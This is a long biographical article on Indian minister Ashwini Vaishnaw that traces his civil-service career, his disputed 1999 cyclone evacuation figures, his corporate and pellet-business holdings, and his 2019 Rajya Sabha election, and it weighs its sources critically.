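# Ashwini Vaishnaw: career from civil servant and industry executive to India's IT minister

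## Engineering studies and civil service career, 1991 to 2008

Ashwini Vaishnaw, born in 1970 in Jodhpur, in the western state of Rajasthan, is India's minister of railways, of information and broadcasting, and of electronics and information technology. The electronics and information technology ministry, known as MeitY, is responsible for the country's policy on artificial intelligence. Vaishnaw belongs to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and has represented the eastern state of Odisha in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, since June 2019. He entered politics after about fourteen years in government service and about a decade in business.

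| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Engineering degree, Jodhpur |
| 1994 | Master's degree, IIT Kanpur; entry into the civil service |
| 1994–2003 | Postings in Odisha, among them collector of Balasore (in 1999) and of Cuttack (2001–03) |
| 2003–04 | Deputy secretary in the Prime Minister's Office |
| From 2004 | Private secretary to the former prime minister A.B. Vajpayee |
| 2006–08 | Deputy chairman of Mormugao Port Trust, Goa |
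| From 2008 | MBA at Wharton, then GE, Siemens and his own companies |
| June 2019 | Member of the Rajya Sabha |
| July 2021 | Minister of railways, of communications, and of electronics and information technology |
| June 2024 | Gives up communications, takes on information and broadcasting |

### The service he joined

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) is India's senior generalist civil service. Candidates enter through a national examination, and the government then assigns each recruit to a state. Officers are identified throughout their careers by their batch, which is their year of entry, and their cadre, which is their state. Vaishnaw belonged to the 1994 batch and the Odisha cadre.

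IAS officers are generalists, and an engineer may spend a career in the service without doing any engineering. The posts that the Government of Odisha (2022) lists for its IAS officers include transport commissioner, excise commissioner, labour commissioner, director of tourism, director of textiles and secretary in charge of a whole department.

The most important posting for a young officer is district collector, the head of a district's administration. The title goes back to the revenue officers of British rule, and the Cuttack district administration's list of collectors (2023) begins in 1803. Collectors still handle revenue, and the Balasore Collectorate's public handbook also lists sections for land acquisition and for monitoring development works. In a disaster, the collector makes the decisions and many other people carry them out. Under the Balasore district administration's *District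 Disaster Management Plan* (2019), the collector is "team leader", and field officers from revenue, health, agriculture, irrigation and other departments are expected to know their roles in advance.

### Education and early postings

Vaishnaw graduated in electronics and communications from MBM Engineering College in Jodhpur in 1991, with a gold medal, according to Business Standard's *Ashwini Vaishnaw*. He then completed an M.Tech in industrial management and engineering in 1994 at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kanpur, one of the country's most selective engineering schools, according to its alumni profile, *Mr. Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The same year, he came 27th in the civil service examination and chose the IAS, as The Week, a news magazine, reported when he joined the cabinet. The Week also reported that he was top of his class at IIT Kanpur, which may well be true, but it attributed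 this to his own website.

He held district postings in Sundargarh, Balasore and Cuttack. The Cuttack district administration dates his term there to 2001–03.

Most public information about how he worked comes from ThePrint's *The ex-IAS officer who is bringing Narendra Modi and Naveen Patnaik together*, published in June 2019, when officials were discussing his nomination to Parliament. A serving IAS officer who had been his senior in Odisha said that superiors and colleagues spoke well of him and that he "always maintained an extremely low profile". An official who had worked in the Prime Minister's Office called him efficient, low-key and affable. ThePrint named none of these people, and they were describing a man whose career was plainly advancing. Still, their descriptions agree, and nobody in the article disputed his competence, including a BJP leader who was baffled by the nomination.

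The same senior officer said that the job of Cuttack collector was "considered a prized post". According to the officer, "it is said" that Pyari Mohan Mohapatra, then the closest political adviser to Odisha's chief minister Naveen Patnaik, recommended Vaishnaw for it after seeing his work in Balasore. This is service gossip, though the officer was well placed to hear it.

### The super cyclone of October 1999

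Vaishnaw's work in Balasore was the response to a cyclone. Balasore (also spelled Baleshwar) is the northernmost district on Odisha's coast, where three trains collided in 2023 while Vaishnaw was minister of railways. In October 1999, two cyclones struck the state, then spelled Orissa, within eleven days. The second, among the worst in India's history, hit on 29 October. The Rajya Sabha's *Information to the House Latest Position, Relating to the Severe Cyclone* (1999) is the transcript of a junior agriculture minister's statement that day. The minister told members that the eye had hit the coast at the port of Paradip that morning, with winds of up to 260 km an hour.

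The fullest account of Vaishnaw's part in the response to the storm is in his official biography, the Department of Telecommunications' *Shri Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2019). (The page is dated 2019, but its text calls him a cabinet minister, so it must date from July 2021 or later.) The biography first credits his team in Balasore, which "effectively used technology and mobilized people", and then credits Vaishnaw alone. It says he tracked the storm accurately using the website of the Joint Typhoon Warning Center (JTWC), a forecasting office of the US navy and air force. He then went to the people in the villages in its path and, according to the biography, "evacuated more than half a million people" just before landfall, which helped to save thousands of lives.

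The tracking and the evacuation need separate treatment, because the evidence for them is very different.

The account of Vaishnaw tracking the storm is believable. OrissaPOST's *Vaishnaw helped govt in tackling Super Cyclone* (2021) reports that he collected information from a US Navy website and sent regular reports to the chief secretary, the state's top civil servant. The Week has the same story. Both articles appeared more than twenty years after the storm, in the week he became a minister, and may share a source. But the story fits what forecasters have since admitted about that night. In Odisha Bytes' *1999 Super Cyclone In Odisha*, Mrutyunjay Mohapatra, who later headed the India Meteorological Department, recalls predicting on the afternoon of 28 October that the storm would make landfall near Paradip. By evening the department's Kolkata office had moved the forecast to Sagar Island,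 in West Bengal, on the far side of Balasore, and during the night the office moved it back. Warnings went out by telegram and teleprinter, and could take almost five hours to get from the state capital to an outlying district. A collector who had an internet connection and checked a second forecast would have had a real advantage.

The biography's evacuation figure is hard to reconcile with other counts. Sinha's *Report on Recovery and Reconstruction Following the Orissa Super Cyclone*, written for the Asian Disaster Reduction Center, an intergovernmental body, gives a total of nearly 150,000 people moved from coastal villages in five districts (Puri, Bhadrak, Jagatsinghpur, Kendrapara and Balasore). Even if all of them had lived in Balasore, the total would be less than a third of the biography's figure. On the day of landfall, the agriculture minister gave a lower count of more than 55,000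 "as per the reports received till now". That was an interim number from a state whose telephones had failed, so it should carry little weight by itself.

These figures do not all count the same thing. Sinha's covers people the authorities moved out of coastal villages after the warnings, when they had asked everyone within ten kilometres of the sea to leave. It would miss families who walked to a relative's brick house on their own, and it has no source or district breakdown. The biography's figure might include such people. It might also include people who moved during the floods afterwards, though its wording ("just before the cyclone hit the coast") suggests otherwise. Nobody has published a district record that would settle the question.

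ReliefWeb (1999), the United Nations' information service for relief agencies, reproduced an official table from early December that put the number of people affected by the storm in Balasore at 1,228,000. The biography's half a million evacuees would be about 40% of them. According to Odisha Bytes, there were only 21 cyclone shelters at the time, and few solid buildings in the coastal villages. *Reports on Impending Cyclone over Bay Of Bengal* (2021), from the state's disaster authority, OSDMA, lists 1,240 shelters in Balasore alone. When Cyclone Phailin approached in 2013, Odisha and neighbouring Andhra Pradesh together moved about a million people, which *A Great Escape from the Bay of Bengal "Super Sapphire-Phailin" Tropical Cyclone* (2015) calls a record. The biography's figure would mean that one district officer moved half as many people fourteen years earlier, with hardly any shelters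 and a forecast that changed twice overnight.

The weather service had issued cyclone warnings three days ahead, but by Sinha's account the administration learned only at 5:30 on the morning of 29 October that this was a super cyclone. It told the collectors at once, and two hours later the state's communications collapsed. An evacuation of half a million people would have had to start well before then, based on Vaishnaw's own reading of the American data. His admirers say this is what happened. It is possible in principle, but it would have been extraordinary for the newspapers to miss it.

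#### Why the low death toll does not settle it

Balasore had few deaths. ReliefWeb's *India cyclone* (1999) gave the official count a month after the storm as 9,885 dead, including 49 from Balasore and 8,119 from Jagatsinghpur. The evacuation may explain Balasore's low count, but these figures alone don't establish that.

The trouble is where the storm came ashore. Paradip is in Jagatsinghpur district, roughly 130 km down the coast from Balasore town, and Odisha Bytes puts the exact landfall a little further away still, to the southwest of the port. Two other districts, Kendrapara and Bhadrak, lie in between. Setting the four in order along the coast, with ReliefWeb's figures for each and a death rate worked out from them, gives this:

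| District, from landfall northwards | Deaths | People affected | Deaths per 100,000 affected | Houses damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatsinghpur | 8,119 | 1,200,000 | 677 | 284,337 |
| Kendrapara | 469 | 1,400,000 | 34 | 279,091 |
| Bhadrak | 98 | 1,347,000 | 7 | 116,880 |
| Balasore | 49 | 1,228,000 | 4 | 96,830 |

Deaths fell consistently with distance from the landfall, and so did damage to houses, which a collector's evacuation could not prevent. Balasore's toll is about what one would expect from the toll in Bhadrak, which had a different administration.

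The storm surge was the main cause of death. *Orissa super cyclone*, a paper in the India Meteorological Department's journal, attributes nearly 10,000 deaths to a surge of more than 20 feet. Sinha writes that seawater flooded the districts of Kendrapara, Jagatsinghpur and Puri, reaching 26 km inland. Sinha does not list Balasore, though an Associated Press reporter saw fishermen casting nets in flooded crop fields near Chandipur, on the Balasore coast, only a kilometre from the shoreline.

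The table also allows a rough check on the claim of "thousands of lives" saved. If people in Balasore had died at Bhadrak's rate, the district would have lost about 90 people instead of 49. At Kendrapara's rate, it would have lost about 410. A toll of 2,000 would require a rate nearly five times Kendrapara's, even though Balasore was further from the eye of the cyclone. The comparison is crude because the authorities moved people in those districts too and the population figures are round. It suggests that Vaishnaw's precautions could have saved dozens of lives, perhaps a few hundred, but thousands in Balasore alone seems unlikely. The benefit could have been larger if his reports to the chief secretary helped other districts act sooner, but the toll in Jagatsinghpur suggests that little of the warning reached the people who most needed it.

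#### Reports from the time

News from Balasore that week was mostly about floods. The storm weakened after landfall and drifted slowly up the coast, bringing rain. Das (1999), in *Killer winds ravage eastern India*, reported from the town that two-thirds of the district was said to be under water. According to Rediff's *Rescue and relief work begins in devastated Orissa* (1999), the army rescued 6,000 people marooned at Balasore. CNN, in a bulletin collected in the Asian Disaster Reduction Center's *India*, reported that 15,000 people were sheltering in one college building in the town. Two days later, in Rediff's *Toll in Orissa may even cross 10,000* (1999), an army spokesman said that columns were working around Balasore and Soro and that more than 12,000 people had been evacuated from 74 villages.

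People in Balasore did leave their homes in large numbers, but the counts are in the thousands and tens of thousands. They include people rescued after the storm struck, and soldiers did much of the rescue work.

One dispatch quotes the collector himself. Misra (1999), *Relief begins arriving as grim task of counting the dead*, the Associated Press report with the fishermen, names him as "Asim Kumar Vaishnav", chief administrator of Baleshwar and head of relief operations in and around the district. The first name is wrong, but the office and surname fit, and IIT Kanpur gives his full name as Ashwini Kumar Vaishnaw. He called the flooding the worst in a hundred years and estimated the cyclone damage at more than 100 billion rupees. The article gives no evacuation figure, but it reports that questions were emerging about slow evacuation across the state and that many families camped on their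 roofs were refusing to go to government shelters.

Rediff correspondent Pratap Patnaik (1999) wrote in *More 'will die' if relief fails to reach them* that more than 95% of the 15 million people on the Orissa coast had stayed in their villages despite the warnings. If this journalist's estimate is right, at most 750,000 people on the entire coast moved, and Balasore would have to account for two-thirds of them.

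Vaishnaw's official biography supports the half-million figure, but all the other evidence is against it. A fair account of what he did in October 1999 is more modest but still creditable. He probably found a better forecast than the one he was sent and passed it to his superiors. He ran a district where some evacuation took place and few people died, and he directed the relief afterwards. His staff, the army and the villagers moved and fed people.

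The biography also claims that his evacuation strategy became standard procedure throughout eastern India. Mass evacuation did become standard there. Sinha attributes this to institutional changes after the storm, when the state set up a permanent disaster authority, and United Nations agencies and the British government paid for village contingency plans, drills and trained volunteers. *A Great Escape* gives much of the credit for 2013 to better forecasts. Vaishnaw's example may have had some influence inside the Odisha government, but neither account relies on it. The World Economic Forum's *Ashwini Vaishnaw*, a 2026 profile that otherwise follows the official text almost word for word, leaves out the whole cyclone passage.

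### The Prime Minister's Office

The storm brought Vaishnaw to the attention of people in Delhi. Ashok Saikia, a joint secretary in the Prime Minister's Office (PMO), had coordinated cyclone relief in Odisha and was impressed by what he saw of Vaishnaw there, according to a former PMO official who spoke to ThePrint. ThePrint's other source says that Mohapatra, the adviser said to have got him the Cuttack posting, put his name forward in 2002. Patnaik's party, the Biju Janata Dal (BJD), was then an ally of the BJP, so a recommendation from Odisha's government carried some weight. Vaishnaw left Odisha in 2003 to become a deputy secretary in the PMO under A.B. Vajpayee, the first prime minister from the BJP.

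Vaishnaw was a deputy secretary, a middle-ranking official, for about a year. He worked on public-private partnerships, contracts under which a private firm finances, builds or runs a road, port or airport in return for fees or payments. They appeal to governments short of money because the firm provides the capital, and users or later budgets repay it. Much depends on who bears the loss if traffic is lower than expected, how long the firm keeps the tolls, and what happens if it fails. With a framework that sets these terms once, the government does not have to negotiate them separately for each project.

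The official biography is more careful here than it is about the cyclone, placing him in "the team" that set up the framework. IIT Kanpur writes that he "contributed", and ThePrint says he pushed for the model. None of them attributes a specific rule or contract to him. The biography credits the framework with "thousands of kilometres" of highways, as well as seaports and airports. Those took many years, several governments and a lot of private money, so a year's work by one deputy secretary can explain only a small part of them.

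After Vajpayee's coalition lost the 2004 general election, Vaishnaw became the former prime minister's private secretary, with an office at Vajpayee's residence on Krishna Menon Marg in Delhi. ThePrint also loosely describes him as having been private secretary to the prime minister, but in its more detailed account, and in The Week's, he took the job after the defeat. The job therefore brought him close to the BJP's most senior figure but gave him no role in running the country. The former PMO official thought he was good at the work but could sense that "he was not satisfied with what he was doing".

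### Mormugao port

In 2006 he moved to Goa as deputy chairman of the Mormugao Port Trust, the public body that ran a large port built up on iron ore exports. IIT Kanpur and ThePrint both give this title. The Department of Telecommunications says he "led the operation and development" of the port and "conceived and developed" projects for cruise terminals, a coal terminal and the modernisation of the iron ore terminals. His post was senior and carried wide responsibilities, but it ranked below that of chairman.

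It is doubtful that Vaishnaw conceived the passenger terminal, because an earlier chairman of the port, P.K. Mohanty, had already announced one. Goanews' *MPT plans world-class passenger terminal* reports Mohanty's plan for a terminal to attract tourists, at a cost of Rs 100 crore (1 billion rupees). The article gives the port's age as 116, which dates the announcement to about 2001, when Vaishnaw was starting work in Cuttack. He may have revived or redrawn the plan. Others also contributed to planning during his time at the port. MaritimeNews' *Mormugao Port* describes a 2007 business plan, with a development strategy and a seven-year horizon, for which the port hired the engineering consultants Halcrow, working with Ernst & Young.

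In December 2011 a member of Parliament asked the shipping minister to explain delays to a coal terminal at Mormugao port's berth 7 (Rajya Sabha, 2011). The Dollar Business reported that the berth opened in June 2014 and that a cruise terminal was still under construction at a cost of Rs 8.79 crore, less than a tenth of the sum Mohanty had announced. Vaishnaw had left in July 2008, after two years at the port, for business school in the United States. Others finished the coal berth six years later, which limits the credit he can take for it, though large port projects often take this long and an official who prepares one well deserves some.

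## Wharton, GE, Siemens and his own companies, 2008 to 2021

Vaishnaw began an MBA in finance and strategy at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in 2008, according to The Week. In a television interview quoted on the website Global Indian, a classmate called him one of the most brilliant people in the class. By 2021 he had worked for two makers of railway equipment, founded car-parts businesses and, through a company of his own, become part-owner of a large iron ore plant in Odisha. The plant is the source of most of his declared wealth and has drawn most of the criticism of his business career.

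### Leaving the civil service

Accounts of when he left the IAS differ by two years. The Week reports that he resigned in 2008 to join the MBA course. ThePrint reports that he went to Wharton in July 2008 and "sought voluntary retirement" in 2009. Counterview's *Will Vaishnaw, close to Modi since Vajpayee days, ever be turnaround man*, a blog post written soon after he became a minister, puts his exit in 2010 and corrects a newspaper that had given 2008. Indian Masterminds' *What a journey Mr Ashwini Vaishnaw* also gives 2010.

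Part of the confusion is about how he left the civil service. An officer on study leave remains in the service and is expected to return. An officer who resigns forfeits the pension, while one who retires voluntarily keeps a pension but must have served a minimum number of years. *The Unusual Trajectory of Railway Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's Career*, a critical article on the investigative journalist Paranjoy Guha Thakurta's site, paranjoy.in, says Vaishnaw went to the United States on study leave and quit when he returned. A contemporary of his told the site that voluntary retirement requires 20 years of service. Vaishnaw joined in 1994, so he had served 16 years at most.

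Vaishnaw most likely took study leave in 2008, asked to leave the civil service in 2009 and resigned with effect from 2010. ThePrint's "voluntary retirement" is probably a loose term for this resignation. If so, he gave up a pension that he could have secured by staying until 2014.

Vaishnaw has said he moved to private companies because repaying his loan on an IAS salary would have taken too long. "After my MBA in Wharton, I was deep in debt," Counterview quotes him as saying. A retired colleague gave ThePrint the same explanation in 2019, two years before Vaishnaw became a minister.

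Alexander Luke, a former IAS officer known for reviving loss-making state companies in Gujarat, disputed this on Twitter, writing that the government had sent Vaishnaw to Wharton. Luke was not a neutral source, as he also suggested that Modi should have picked Luke himself for the railways instead. Two unnamed Gujarat officials told Counterview that Vaishnaw would have needed the government's permission to go, and that it had a scheme that paid up to Rs 8 lakh (800,000 rupees, less than $20,000 at the time) towards officers' study abroad. That was a small part of the cost of two years at Wharton. Neither official said that Vaishnaw had received the money, and even if he had, he could still have come home with a large debt.

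### GE and Siemens

His first private employer was GE Transportation, the locomotive business of the American conglomerate General Electric. IIT Kanpur gives his post as managing director, and The Week, relying on his website, adds that he covered South Asia. A managing director normally runs an Indian company, but ThePrint gives his title as "managing director (commercial)", which sounds more like a head of sales. He then joined Siemens, the German engineering group, as vice president for locomotives and head of urban infrastructure strategy.

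GE sold diesel locomotives in India. Siemens sold electric locomotive equipment, signalling and other systems for railways and cities. Indian Railways, the state-owned network that Vaishnaw now oversees, was the most important customer for both. A former official who understood government contracts was valuable to such companies.

There is very little evidence of how well Vaishnaw did at GE and Siemens. The profiles give his titles but no contracts he won, sales figures or exact dates. He cannot have run GE's Indian locomotive business for long. *Growth locomotive!* (Mudholkar, 2018) profiled Nalin Jain, who had by then run the business for almost six years, which dates his appointment to 2012. Under Jain, GE later won an order for 1,000 diesel locomotives worth $2.6 billion, which it called its largest deal in a century of business in India. Vaishnaw may have helped lay the groundwork for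 that order, but none of these accounts credits him with doing so. If he left the IAS in 2010 and turned to his own companies in 2012, he held both jobs within about two years.

The Siemens job became an issue again after he took charge of the railways. In December 2022 his ministry chose Siemens to build 1,200 electric locomotives and maintain them for 35 years, a contract worth about Rs 26,000 crore (a crore is 10 million). The Wire (2025) asked whether this was a conflict of interest. The ministry replied that he had no part in evaluating the bids. It said Siemens and its French rival Alstom had scored equally on technical grounds, and Siemens had offered the lower price.

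His financial disclosures offer some support for the ministry's position. The Prime Minister's Office's *Statement of Assets and Liabilities for Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2021), dated the day he joined the cabinet, lists about Rs 15.5 lakh in a Siemens pension fund and no Siemens shares. The office's *Details of Assets and Liabilities as on 31.03.2022* no longer lists the fund, and the ministry invited bids three weeks after that date. He had also left Siemens about a decade earlier. The case for a conflict of interest therefore looks weak, though it would have been better if the ministry had named the losing bidder when it announced the contract.

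### Car parts in Gujarat

Vaishnaw then went into business for himself. The table gives his role in each of the main companies.

| Company | Business | His role | Left the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Tee Auto Logistics | Car parts | Founder and director | May 2017 |
| Vee Gee Auto Components | Car parts | Founder and director | May 2017 |
| Adler Industrial Services | Holding shares and trading in the pellet business | Owner of 80% in 2021 | By July 2021 |
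| Thriveni Pellets | Owner of the pellet plant's operating company | Director from November 2017 | June 2019 |
| Brahmani River Pellets | Iron ore pellets | Director from February 2018, then managing director | July 2021 |

IIT Kanpur says he set up Three Tee and Vee Gee in Gujarat in 2012. The Week reports four units there, supplying Suzuki, Honda and the motorcycle maker Hero. Three Tee's registration number, which he included in his 2021 statement, dates from 2011 and is from Haryana, which borders Delhi, though a company can register in one state and run factories in another.

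Counterview tried to find out what had become of the factories but could not. One Gujarat official "vaguely remembers" a unit. Another said he would have known about it if it had been important. A third was sure that Vaishnaw had set up nothing in the state and thought the business was a partnership in Gurgaon, Haryana. These accounts are weak evidence against the factories' existence, since officials have little reason to remember a small parts supplier, but they suggest that the businesses were not large.

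Vaishnaw left the boards of both companies in 2017, according to The Wire, but he kept investments in car parts. In July 2021 he valued his shares in Three Tee at Rs 4.79 crore and those in 3T Industrial Solutions, another car-parts company, at Rs 2.15 crore. He had also lent Three Tee Rs 1.77 crore. Vee Gee does not appear among his holdings. His shares in Adler, by comparison, were worth Rs 61.44 crore.

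### The pellet plant

Iron ore mining produces a lot of dust, which is too fine to go straight into a blast furnace, so pellet plants roll it into small balls and bake them hard. Brahmani River Pellets has a pellet plant at Jajpur, in Odisha, that can make 4 million tonnes a year. A 212 km pipeline feeds it with ground ore mixed with water, according to Machinist's *Tata Steel to acquire 50.01 percent stake in Thriveni Pellets* (2025).

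In December 2016, Tata Steel agreed to buy Brahmani River Pellets, valuing it at Rs 900 crore including debt. The agreement expired the following autumn before the parties had met its conditions, according to Kallanish's *Tata Steel abandons Brahmani pellet plant acquisition*. In November 2017, Vaishnaw and the mining businessman B. Prabhakaran incorporated Thriveni Pellets, according to paranjoy.in. By April 2018, Thriveni Pellets had taken 49% of Brahmani River Pellets. A company in the JSW steel group took another 49% and a smaller steelmaker the remaining 2%, according to BigMint's *India's BRPL Eyes 85% Capacity Utilisation in FY'19* (2018). Thriveni Pellets later became the sole owner.

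Vaishnaw gave up his directorship of Thriveni Pellets in June 2019, the month he entered Parliament. He stayed at Brahmani River Pellets for another two years while serving in Parliament, and according to paranjoy.in he was its managing director until three days before he joined the cabinet.

When he joined the cabinet, he declared that he had resigned from the boards of all his enterprises and "handed over the functioning to professionals". He kept his shares. paranjoy.in reports that members of his family remained directors of companies he had been associated with, including Adler. This is compatible with his declaration, because directors need not run a company from day to day.

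Brahmani River Pellets seems to have been a sound business. It aimed to run at 80–85% of capacity in the year after the takeover. *Brahmani River Pellets Limited* (2024), by the credit-rating agency ICRA, described the company as one of the largest pellet makers. Vaishnaw's profiles do not give production or profit figures for his years in charge, so it is hard to tell how much of this was his doing.

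### Adler's growth

Vaishnaw owned his part of the pellet business through Adler Industrial Services, a private company registered in 2015. *The Midas touch of Ashwini Vaishnaw*, a joint investigation by Deep and Jha for the news sites Newslaundry and The News Minute, reported that Adler's revenue had risen from Rs 45 lakh to more than Rs 323 crore within six years. It also reported that he had invested Rs 1 lakh in the company and that his shares now had a book value of more than Rs 113 crore.

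Revenue therefore grew about 718-fold, roughly tripling every year for six years. The book value of the shares was about 11,300 times the sum invested. Both multiples are surprisingly large and need careful interpretation.

In 2021, Vaishnaw described Adler as a "holding and trading company" for Brahmani River Pellets. A trader that buys pellets for Rs 100 and sells them for Rs 102 records Rs 102 of revenue but earns only about Rs 2. If most of Adler's sales were of this kind, its Rs 323 crore of revenue might have left a fairly small profit.

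The second multiple is high in large part because the starting figure is tiny. In July 2021 Adler had 10,000 shares, of which Vaishnaw held 8,000. At the usual face value of Rs 10 each, 10,000 shares come to Rs 1 lakh, a common starting sum for a private company in India. Founders often put in a token amount as share capital and finance the business with loans and profits, so almost any successful company will show a very high multiple when measured against that amount.

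Book value is what a company owns according to its accounts, minus what it owes. A rise of this size means that Adler accumulated assets, through retained profits or gains on its investments. Outside shareholders did not supply the money, at least up to 2021, because the family held all the shares. But book value is not cash in Vaishnaw's hands, and a buyer might pay much more or much less. Nor does it explain how a company with Rs 1 lakh of capital came to own part of a business that had bought into such a large plant. Adler might have borrowed, used early trading profits or received its shares cheaply from its partner. These explanations would have very different implications, and his declarations do not show which is right.

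The declarations do confirm the scale. Ministers list their "unquoted securities", meaning shares that do not trade on a stock exchange, at book value:

| Date | Vaishnaw's unquoted securities | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2021 | Rs 68.38 crore | |
| 31 March 2022 | Rs 88.02 crore | +29% in one year |
| 31 March 2024 | Rs 114.46 crore | +30% in two years |

The first figure exactly matches the total for the companies in his July 2021 statement, 90% of which was Adler. The last figure comes from the Prime Minister's Office's *Details of Assets and Liabilities as on 31.03.2024*, where he declared total assets of Rs 131.9 crore. The Association for Democratic Reforms, a group that studies politicians' finances, put the total at Rs 144 crore in June 2024, according to Editorji's *99% of new ministers are crorepatis, shows ADR report*. By either figure, most of his wealth was in private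 companies. Their book value grew by two-thirds in roughly his first three years as a minister, much more slowly than in Adler's early years.

Tata Steel returned in December 2025 and agreed to buy 50.01% of Thriveni Pellets for up to Rs 636 crore, a market price that values the whole company at about Rs 1,270 crore. The seller was Prabhakaran's Thriveni Earthmovers, and Lloyds Metals and Energy held the remaining 49.99%, according to India Infoline's *Tata Steel to Acquire 50.01% Stake in Thriveni Pellets for ₹636 Crore* (2025). Adler was no longer a shareholder. ICRA's *Brahmani River Pellets Limited* (2026) lists it, misspelled as "Alder", as a former owner alongside Thriveni Earthmovers.

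It is unclear how large Adler's stake was or what Adler received. At Tata's price, and if Vaishnaw still owned 80% of Adler, a stake of about 11% in Thriveni Pellets would have been enough to match the Rs 113 crore book value of his shares. If the stake was larger, book value would have understated his wealth. The Prime Minister's Office's *Assets and Liabilities of the Union Council of Ministers* lists further declarations, as of 31 March 2025. Any large profit on a sale should raise Adler's book value in the next declaration.

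A smaller asset, a plot of land in Odisha's capital, Bhubaneswar, has also caused controversy. Vaishnaw bought it from the city's development authority for Rs 3.61 lakh in 2003, while still an IAS officer. paranjoy.in says he got it under a "discretionary quota", which let officials choose the buyers, and that the state cancelled the allotments in 2014 after an inquiry. In 2024 he still listed a plot bought from the authority in 2003 among his assets, so the cancellation either did not cover it or did not last. The site describes a police complaint about the officials who handed out plots, but does not say that the complaint accused Vaishnaw. He had not answered the site's questions when the article appeared.

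### The association with B. Prabhakaran

Prabhakaran runs Thriveni Earthmovers, one of India's largest mining contractors. The M.B. Shah Commission, an official inquiry into illegal mining, named him in its 2013 report on Odisha, according to an Outlook article quoted by paranjoy.in. The authorities also arrested him over the mining scandal, which reportedly ran from 2004 to 2012. paranjoy.in mentions no conviction.

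Critics object that Vaishnaw, a former Odisha official, made his fortune alongside such a man and then entered Parliament with the support of the state's ruling party. Congress politicians used the connection against his candidacy in 2019. The News Minute's version of the Adler investigation says his return to Odisha was tied to the "mining baron" and suggests that the partnership helped his political rise.

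The alleged offences ended in 2012, five years before the two men set up Thriveni Pellets. Vaishnaw spent that period in Delhi, Goa and the United States and then at GE and Siemens, and none of these articles accuses him of taking part in illegal mining. They object to his choice of partner and to what the partner may have gained from it. JSW's chairman, Sajjan Jindal, made the same choice, joining the board of Brahmani River Pellets in the same month as Vaishnaw and Prabhakaran. But Jindal had not been a civil servant in the state, so the comparison answers only part of the criticism.

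The most serious and least supported claim comes from an unnamed former member of Parliament, who told paranjoy.in that a company in which Vaishnaw had an interest won a mining block in neighbouring Jharkhand and gave it up to a politically connected businessman. The former member offered no details, and the site said it could not verify the story. No court, commission or regulator appears to have made a finding against Vaishnaw over his business dealings.

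Vaishnaw replied in an interview with the Hindustan Times, which paranjoy.in quotes. "I feel let down when people target my integrity," he said, adding that he had led a transparent life. He said he had wanted to build a pellet business that could support 1,500 families, and later 5,000, and that the plant gave subsidised food even to contract workers. This may fairly describe his motives, but it does not explain how he and Prabhakaran became partners or how Adler paid for its share.

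## Election from Odisha and appointment to the cabinet

Vaishnaw entered Parliament in June 2019, six days after joining a political party for the first time. "I never had a fascination for politics," he told the Hindustan Times in an interview quoted by paranjoy.in. He said the offer to contest had surprised him, and it also surprised many politicians in Odisha. The BJP had far too few legislators in the state to elect him, so he owed his seat to the BJD, which had just beaten the BJP in the state election.

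### How states elect the Rajya Sabha

State legislators choose most members of the Rajya Sabha, normally for six-year terms. OrissaPOST explains that they use the single transferable vote rather than voting separately for each seat. Each legislator ranks the candidates. A candidate who reaches a set number of votes, the quota, wins a seat, and any votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If seats remain, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer that candidate's votes in the same way.

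The quota is the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats, taken up to the next whole number. Odisha's assembly has 147 members, so for three seats the calculation is 147 ÷ 4 = 36.75, and a candidate needs 37 votes. At most three candidates can reach 37, because four would need 148 votes.

When members leave their seats early, the Election Commission holds a separate by-election for each vacancy, so a candidate needs more than half the votes, or 74 in a full Odisha assembly.

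Often no vote is held, because parties know one another's strength and tend to nominate only as many candidates as they can elect. If the number of candidates left after the withdrawal deadline equals the number of seats, the returning officer, who runs the election, declares them the winners. Vaishnaw has won both of his elections this way.

### The by-election of June 2019

In Odisha's assembly election in the spring of 2019, the BJD won 112 of the 147 seats and the BJP 23, according to Scroll, though PRS Legislative Research's *Profile 17th Odisha Assembly* gives the BJD 113. Four of the BJD's Rajya Sabha members won other seats that spring and resigned. Achyutananda Samanta and Anubhav Mohanty moved to the Lok Sabha, the directly elected lower house of Parliament, while Pratap Keshari Deb and Soumya Ranjan Patnaik moved to the state assembly. Mohanty's term had less than a year left,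 so only the other three seats went to by-elections.

The BJP was 51 votes short of the 74 it needed to win any of the vacancies. A joint election for all three seats would have lowered the quota to 37, but the BJP, Congress and everyone else outside the BJD had only 34 votes between them. Modi and Amit Shah, who was both home minister and BJP president, therefore asked Naveen Patnaik, Odisha's chief minister and the BJD's leader, to support Vaishnaw.

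On 21 June, the BJP and the BJD each named Vaishnaw as its own candidate. According to OrissaPOST's *BJD turns BJP* (2019), the BJP tweeted at 6:15 pm that Vaishnaw was its candidate. At 6:40 Patnaik, who had not seen the tweet, told reporters that the BJD's three candidates were Amar Patnaik, Sasmit Patra and Vaishnaw. At 7:05 he called the reporters back and said, "I think there was some confusion about Ashwini Vaishnaw." He added that the prime minister and the home minister had spoken to him and that the BJD would support Vaishnaw's candidature.

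*Modi asks, Naveen gifts Rajya Sabha seat* (Mohanty, 2019) places the tweet after Patnaik's first announcement, which would make the mistake easier to understand. Mohanty also notes that Vaishnaw belonged to no party that evening. Vaishnaw joined the BJP in Bhubaneswar the next day, 22 June, and filed his nomination on 24 June, according to The Pioneer.

On 28 June, a week before the scheduled vote, the returning officer declared the three candidates elected. Business Standard's *Two BJD, one BJP candidate elected to RS from Odisha* reported that Vaishnaw replaced Soumya Ranjan Patnaik, whose term ran until April 2024.

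### Why the BJD gave up a seat

Patnaik explained that Modi and Shah had asked him. He also praised Vaishnaw, saying he had "served the state well" as an IAS officer. His health minister, Naba Kishore Das, said the decision was in the best interests of the people of Odisha.

The BJP denied that the agreement was covert. OrissaPOST's *RS nominee Ashwini joins BJP* (2019) reported that the party's state president, Basant Panda, rejected talk of a compromise. Dharmendra Pradhan, a BJP minister from Odisha, said the parties had reached an understanding through open discussion and that "in democracies, such agreements happen."

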